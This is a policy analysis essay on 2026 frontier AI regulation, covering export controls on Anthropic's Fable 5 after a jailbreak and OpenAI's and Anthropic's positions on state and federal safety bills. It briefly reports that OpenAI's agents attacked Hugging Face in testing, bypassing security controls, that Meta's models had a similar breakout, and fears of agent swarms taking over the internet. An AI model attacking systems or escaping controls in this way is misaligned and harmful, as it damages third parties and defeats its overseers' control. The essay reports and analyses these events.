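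The letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which the department privately tells a single company that it needs an export license. The government has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this one:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
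- a regulation that allows the department to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were legally questionable. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests the department lacked that authority. The firm saw a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but had never seen that concern used to justify a license requirement for every foreigner in the world.

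The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

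Anthropic disagreed that the jailbreak was serious. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had strong reasons to want this result.

The suspension ended in stages.

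| Date in June and July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them |
| June 18 | Four members of Congress ask for the evidence and legal basis |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and most users were without Fable 5 for about 19 days. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Government researchers tested the classifier, which also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, making the product slightly worse for customers.

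Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models, quickly share information about jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's pledge to address security risks and its agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

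Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ten days after an order that disclaimed any mandatory permit for AI models, the administration had in practice started to require one. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model to approved partners.

### Did Anthropic's response fit its proposal?

Two days after Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block unsafe models, the government blocked a model it considered unsafe, and Anthropic objected. Some critics came close to calling this hypocrisy. Just Security reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that one reaps what one sows.

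Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic argued that the process should rest on a statute and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet those conditions. It had published much the same conditions on June 10, so it did not invent them to contest the order.

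The order falls well short of the framework's standards. The letter gave no specific reasons, and no independent evaluator had publicly found a significant risk of catastrophe. The department did not go to court first. It also singled out one developer, although the framework would require equal treatment of models with similar abilities. The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about several of these issues, including whether other models had the same ability and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

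Anthropic's objections were therefore consistent with its proposal, but the proposal would have required little in this case. If the agency could act only on the four listed violations, it would probably have had no grounds to block Fable 5, and the model would have stayed on sale. That would have been the right outcome if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but it would have left a dangerous product on the market if the government's undisclosed evaluation was correct.

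Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" should make skeptics uneasy, because regulated companies usually say something like this when a rule first hurts them. Anthropic may well have been right, since it believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. But any future regulator who tries to use the power Anthropic wants will hear the same argument.

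The letter threatened prosecution, so Anthropic's compliance reveals almost nothing about its motives. Its restraint is slightly more informative. The lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes came from a customer with employees in Canada. Anthropic negotiated, even though it was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. But it had filed confidentially on June 1 for a stock market listing, and a long court fight over its newest product would have been awkward.

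Anthropic's later statements are better evidence of its sincerity. When the controls ended, it called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, and in July it again asked for a power to slow or block dangerous models. If it had wanted only publicity, it might have dropped the idea after losing its best product for almost three weeks.

But the order also changed what Anthropic stood to gain. The realistic alternative to the framework had been a voluntary scheme, but after June 12 it was a government that might withdraw a model overnight on undisclosed evidence. A statute with listed violations and judicial review would protect Anthropic from that. Supporting the framework was therefore a greater sacrifice, and better evidence of conviction, when Anthropic first published it than when it repeated the request in July. Even in early June, though, Anthropic was already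 in conflict with the Pentagon and could have seen some value in legal limits on officials' power.

### A law for a handful of companies

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* pointed out that Anthropic's rules "target the top" of the industry. A cynic would add that the companies at the top are Anthropic's direct competitors, so Anthropic was asking the government to regulate OpenAI, Google and a few others and exempt everyone else.

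The narrow scope weakens the usual charge of regulatory capture, since any start-up big enough to cross one of the financial thresholds can afford an evaluator. The exemption for smaller companies is arguably too generous, as it is in SB 53, because the rules would not apply to them even if they built a dangerous model. Anthropic conceded that dangerous models may come to need less computing power and suggested a future threshold based on capabilities, but that change alone would not remove the financial thresholds.

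Anthropic would also be one of the first companies covered by the rules. Its revenue is far above the threshold, and by its own account Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A strict cyber test would therefore have threatened Anthropic's newest model before anyone else's. The restriction in June showed that this risk was real, and that a company with a leading model has the most to lose when the government can stop a release.

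The reply has limits, because rules that cover every leading developer can still burden some more than others. A developer that lets anyone download its models cannot comply with a later order to restrict access to them, whereas Anthropic can switch a model off in an evening, as it did on June 12. So Anthropic could still gain an advantage over some rivals, mainly those with open models, while accepting a serious risk to its own products. A purely strategic firm would have sought the advantage without the risk, for example by asking for the reports and evaluators but not the power to block.

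### The September call to slow down

On September 12 Amodei went beyond the framework, which deals with individual models, and argued in another essay that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. He asked companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training. He considered this urgent mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

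He proposed three steps, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarizes:

1. Independent evaluators get the same access as employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where necessary.
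3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In one way this goes further than the June framework, whose evaluators would mainly review finished reports and models. But the commitment is voluntary, like the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February.

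Only the second step would slow anything down, and Anthropic made it depend on other companies. This condition is consistent with its earlier argument about competitive pressure.

Zvi doubts that this excuses Anthropic from going first. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors feel pressure to copy them. Zvi points out that Amodei admits this can work from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing its influence over the industry, and it would mainly lose revenue, shortly before it hopes to sell shares to the public.

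## OpenAI's change of position in 2026

On September 9, 2026, three days before Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. A year earlier it had asked California to accept voluntary agreements instead of state requirements. If the change is real, Anthropic is no longer the only large exception to the claim that frontier developers resist binding rules.

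### The Illinois liability shield

As late as April 2026, OpenAI was backing Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have reduced developers' liability. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable if its model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the protection would apply even if the model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. In return, a developer would have to publish reports on safety, security and transparency, according to a WIRED article excerpted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

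Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when companies do something highly dangerous, their state of mind typically doesn't affect their liability. Under SB 3444, a developer that caused a disaster through ordinary carelessness would not have been liable to its victims.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents.

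OpenAI retreated in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, according to a Transformer report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards harmonized rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for an endorsement. This is a weak excuse, because the shield was the most valuable part of the bill for a developer.

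That week OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a new version of SB 3261. The bill closely resembles SB 53 but also requires independent audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. New York legislators had cut a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after the industry objected. Both companies testified for SB 315 before the Illinois Senate passed it 52 to 5 (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls its audit requirement the first of its kind.

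This endorsement is the best evidence that OpenAI's position had changed. SB 315 was a specific bill that contained a new duty, and senators had not yet voted on it. OpenAI endorsed it about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so embarrassment over the attack can't explain the endorsement.

### Positions on five state bills

The RAISE Act dates below come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and the SB 813 dates come from LegiScan's *CA SB813*. SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws on independent assessors and auditors of AI systems.

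| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (passed June 2025, signed December 19, 2025) | Concerns in June 2025, after passage but before signing; support in December, at signing | Support in December 2025, at signing | None reported |
| SB 3444 | Opposed in April 2026, while pending | Support in April 2026, while pending; rejected the liability shield in May | None reported |
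| SB 315 (signed July 6, 2026) | Support in April 2026 (as SB 3261) and May, before passage | Support in May 2026, before passage | None reported |
| SB 813 (passed August 30, 2026, signed September 9) | None reported | Support on September 9, 2026, after passage | None reported |
| AB 1405 (signed September 9, 2026) | None reported | Support on September 9, 2026, after passage | None reported |

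A company with no reported position may still have lobbied in private or through a trade group. TechNet, which represents Google, told Illinois senators that SB 315 would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists technology trade associations as opponents of SB 813. According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta and Google were pushing for the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Such a moratorium would leave companies with little need to oppose individual state bills.

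The RAISE Act is the clearest case after SB 1047 of Anthropic holding back from a stricter bill. The version that New York legislators passed prohibited companies from releasing models that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Jack Clark complained that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies", but it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. He also complained that some definitions were too broad or unclear, which may have been fair.

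Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) recounts that Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the text with SB 53's exact wording, and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the result. By then the law was close to SB 53, which both companies already had to follow.

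Anthropic may also have softened SB 315. Schweikert says Anthropic, a state agency, the non-profit Secure AI and Senate Republicans requested amendments, but doesn't report who asked for which change. The amendments moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, but they also added requirements for safety frameworks. The liability clause seems inconsistent with Anthropic's attack on SB 3444, though declining to create new liability is much milder than abolishing existing liability.

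### The June blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law, on June 2, 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. OpenAI wanted Congress to start from the duties common to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, then add to them. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year, protect the weights of unreleased models and face "enforceable consequences" for violations, though OpenAI suggested no penalty amounts. OpenAI also rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability, less than three weeks after its retreat in Illinois.

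OpenAI asked for more than Anthropic did in one respect. It proposed requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI models, before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Anthropic's framework relied mainly on evaluators hired by developers.

But OpenAI didn't want CAISI to "approve or block deployments". The center would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress could therefore make the requirement ineffective by underfunding the center.

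OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, warns that there could be a period with neither state law nor working federal safeguards, because Congress can override state laws quickly but evaluation methods and certified assessors will take years to develop. OpenAI's wording puts the federal framework first, but OpenAI also recommended giving CAISI new responsibilities "incrementally", which could make such a gap longer.

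Another weakness became obvious within weeks. OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

### From a warning to states to four endorsements

On July 15, OpenAI was still asking states for restraint. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged them to pass matching laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". He warned against "mission creep", in which states would conduct highly technical reviews or in effect make national security decisions.

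Five days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August technical report on the Hugging Face incident. On August 21 the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The request, quoted by Engadget, concerned conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

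The July attack almost certainly prompted the request, which describes it closely. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. Anthropic had similarly asked for three additions to SB 53 in September 2025, too late to have much effect. In November 2026 Governor Newsom was still recommending wider incident reporting.

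In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9 for national rules on testing, independent assessment, security and incident reporting. He wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He also endorsed four California bills, including some that he admitted OpenAI "did not endorse in the past", and said the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

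OpenAI deserves credit for the admission, but its endorsements came late. California's Senate and Assembly had passed SB 813 ten days earlier, by 39 votes to 0 and 67 to 6. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI endorsed them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had moved somewhat sooner on a child safety bill. Its letter of support to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), is dated August 28.

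Most of the duties in the four bills also fall on someone else:

- SB 813 creates a system of independent organizations to assess AI models. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework.
- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 requires companies that synthesize genes, or make the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards.
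- SB 1119 requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

Only SB 1119 places substantial duties on companies like OpenAI, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The laws on assessors and auditors are useful because mandatory audits won't work without competent auditors. But supporting rules for auditors doesn't show that a developer accepts rules for itself, so SB 315 remains much better evidence than these four endorsements.

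### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This is true of SB 315, but OpenAI's reported support for the RAISE Act came when Hochul signed the weakened version.

OpenAI's claim is misleading for SB 53. Lehane had asked Newsom in August 2025 to count companies with federal or European agreements as compliant. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against it. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim "a little funny".

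Since SB 53 became law, OpenAI has supported using it as a basis for federal legislation and has asked California to strengthen it. That support is real, but it began when OpenAI could no longer influence whether the bill passed.

### What changed OpenAI's position?

Lehane himself attributed the change to growing capabilities. In August OpenAI had said that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and Lehane wrote that AI agents could now do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Amodei gave a similar reason for his change of mind in June. The explanation fits the more urgent tone of OpenAI's September statement, but not the details of its endorsements. A company doesn't need to see a jump in capabilities to decide that auditors should be independent, and AB 1405 had been before the legislature since 2025.

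The Hugging Face attack explains the August request well. It probably also helped move OpenAI from warning states against technical reviews to endorsing SB 813, although Lehane still preferred the federal government to oversee such assessments. The attack came too late to explain SB 315 or the June blueprint.

Public opinion may have mattered throughout. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that 58% of Ohio voters in November thought AI would hurt society. But in an October poll, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Politicians had limited reason to fear losing elections over AI, but OpenAI, which Reuters reported was planning to sell shares, had to care about widespread distrust. Lehane argued openly that technical leadership would "matter little" if people didn't trust AI enough to adopt it. That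 is a commercial reason to want regulation, and he could have held it while also worrying about catastrophe.

OpenAI's wish for one national standard explains more of its conduct than anything else does. The company gave it as a reason for the 2025 letter and for backing SB 3444 and SB 315. It kept this goal as its options for reaching it got worse. In 2025 it could hope that California would accept voluntary agreements. After SB 53 became law and New York copied much of it, the easiest way to get uniform rules was to promote SB 53 everywhere.

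But a desire for uniform state laws doesn't fully explain OpenAI's change of position. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that the audits in SB 315 broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". A company that wanted only matching laws would have objected too, but OpenAI endorsed the audits and later supported them in Massachusetts.

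OpenAI's support for state action is also selective. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the company had not commented on a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including the power to suspend an AI company's operations in the state.

### The moat argument

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposal could create a regulatory "moat". Competitors might have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and review committees, which would also slow their development. OpenAI could afford this more easily than a new company. OpenAI had made the same point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thought that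 the protections might be necessary even if they created a moat.

How much the rules protect large developers from smaller competitors depends on the kind of cost they impose. A fixed cost, such as a review committee, is hardest for small developers to bear. OpenAI also said that its new safeguards "require meaningful compute". The cost of that compute probably rises with the amount of activity a company has to monitor, so a small developer would pay less.

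OpenAI answers that the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. If legislators keep a revenue threshold like SB 53's, this mostly answers Kimura, whose argument assumes that the requirements eventually reach more companies. Kudon objects that $500 million in revenue "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

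The Next Web makes a better version of the argument, which is that well-resourced frontier laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's September list. The rules would therefore add little work for OpenAI, while a company that was catching up would have to build a new department. This is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's sincerity, as it was with Anthropic and SB 53, but a poor reason to oppose the rules, since much of their purpose is to make the least careful large developers catch up.

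Keeping out cheap competitors may be a side benefit of OpenAI's change of position, but it is a weak explanation for it. If that were the company's main aim, open models would have been an obvious target, since Lehane said they compete mostly on cost, control and speed. But he wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

### The White House accord and Congress

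On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported the signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it was voluntary and legally unenforceable.

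Google, Meta and xAI signed this promise, although none had a reported position on any of the five state bills. This is what one would expect if AI developers were reluctant to accept binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign and still want a law, but their signing also helped an administration that preferred self-regulation to argue that a law was unnecessary.

OpenAI's support for federal legislation remained less specific than its support for SB 315. In July Lehane called the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a "productive step forward" but did not fully endorse it. In September he mentioned "several serious frontier safety proposals" in Congress without naming any. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support a law that "materially raises the safety bar" and that Congress should act before it adjourned, which Reuters said would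 be in December. But in August he had told the Guardian that he expected a law early the next year, after a new Congress arrived, so he probably didn't expect Congress to meet that deadline.

He also told the Guardian that a national law should include a way to pause AI development. This was a substantial change from the June blueprint, in which OpenAI had denied CAISI any power to block a release. But OpenAI has not said who could order a pause or on what grounds, so its request is even vaguer than Anthropic's options for blocking a model.

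The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, but not the White House. The Cato Institute expected the administration to resist calls for broad regulation, federal debate to stall and states to introduce more bills. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress does not pass, so OpenAI and Anthropic will get another chance to endorse one before it is clear whether it will pass.

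### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

OpenAI often acted after Anthropic did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 first and backed SB 3261 a month before OpenAI backed that bill's successor. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of permanent access for outside evaluators, which is the clearest case of one company following the other.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably had a small effect on OpenAI's position on state law. The bill was likely to pass anyway, and once it had, OpenAI's interest in uniform rules gave it enough reason to promote the law. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 may have mattered more, because OpenAI could hardly argue that responsible developers needed the bill's liability shield while its main rival publicly rejected it. But legal experts and safety groups were criticizing the bill at the same time, and OpenAI's testimony doesn't show which critics the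 company was answering.

Events better explain what OpenAI did in August and September, but they didn't change every developer's position. Meta disclosed a similar breakout by its own models within days of OpenAI's disclosure. A Google DeepMind employee was among 1,134 AI insiders who asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race, according to The Next Web. Yet neither Meta nor Google is reported to have endorsed any of the five state bills.
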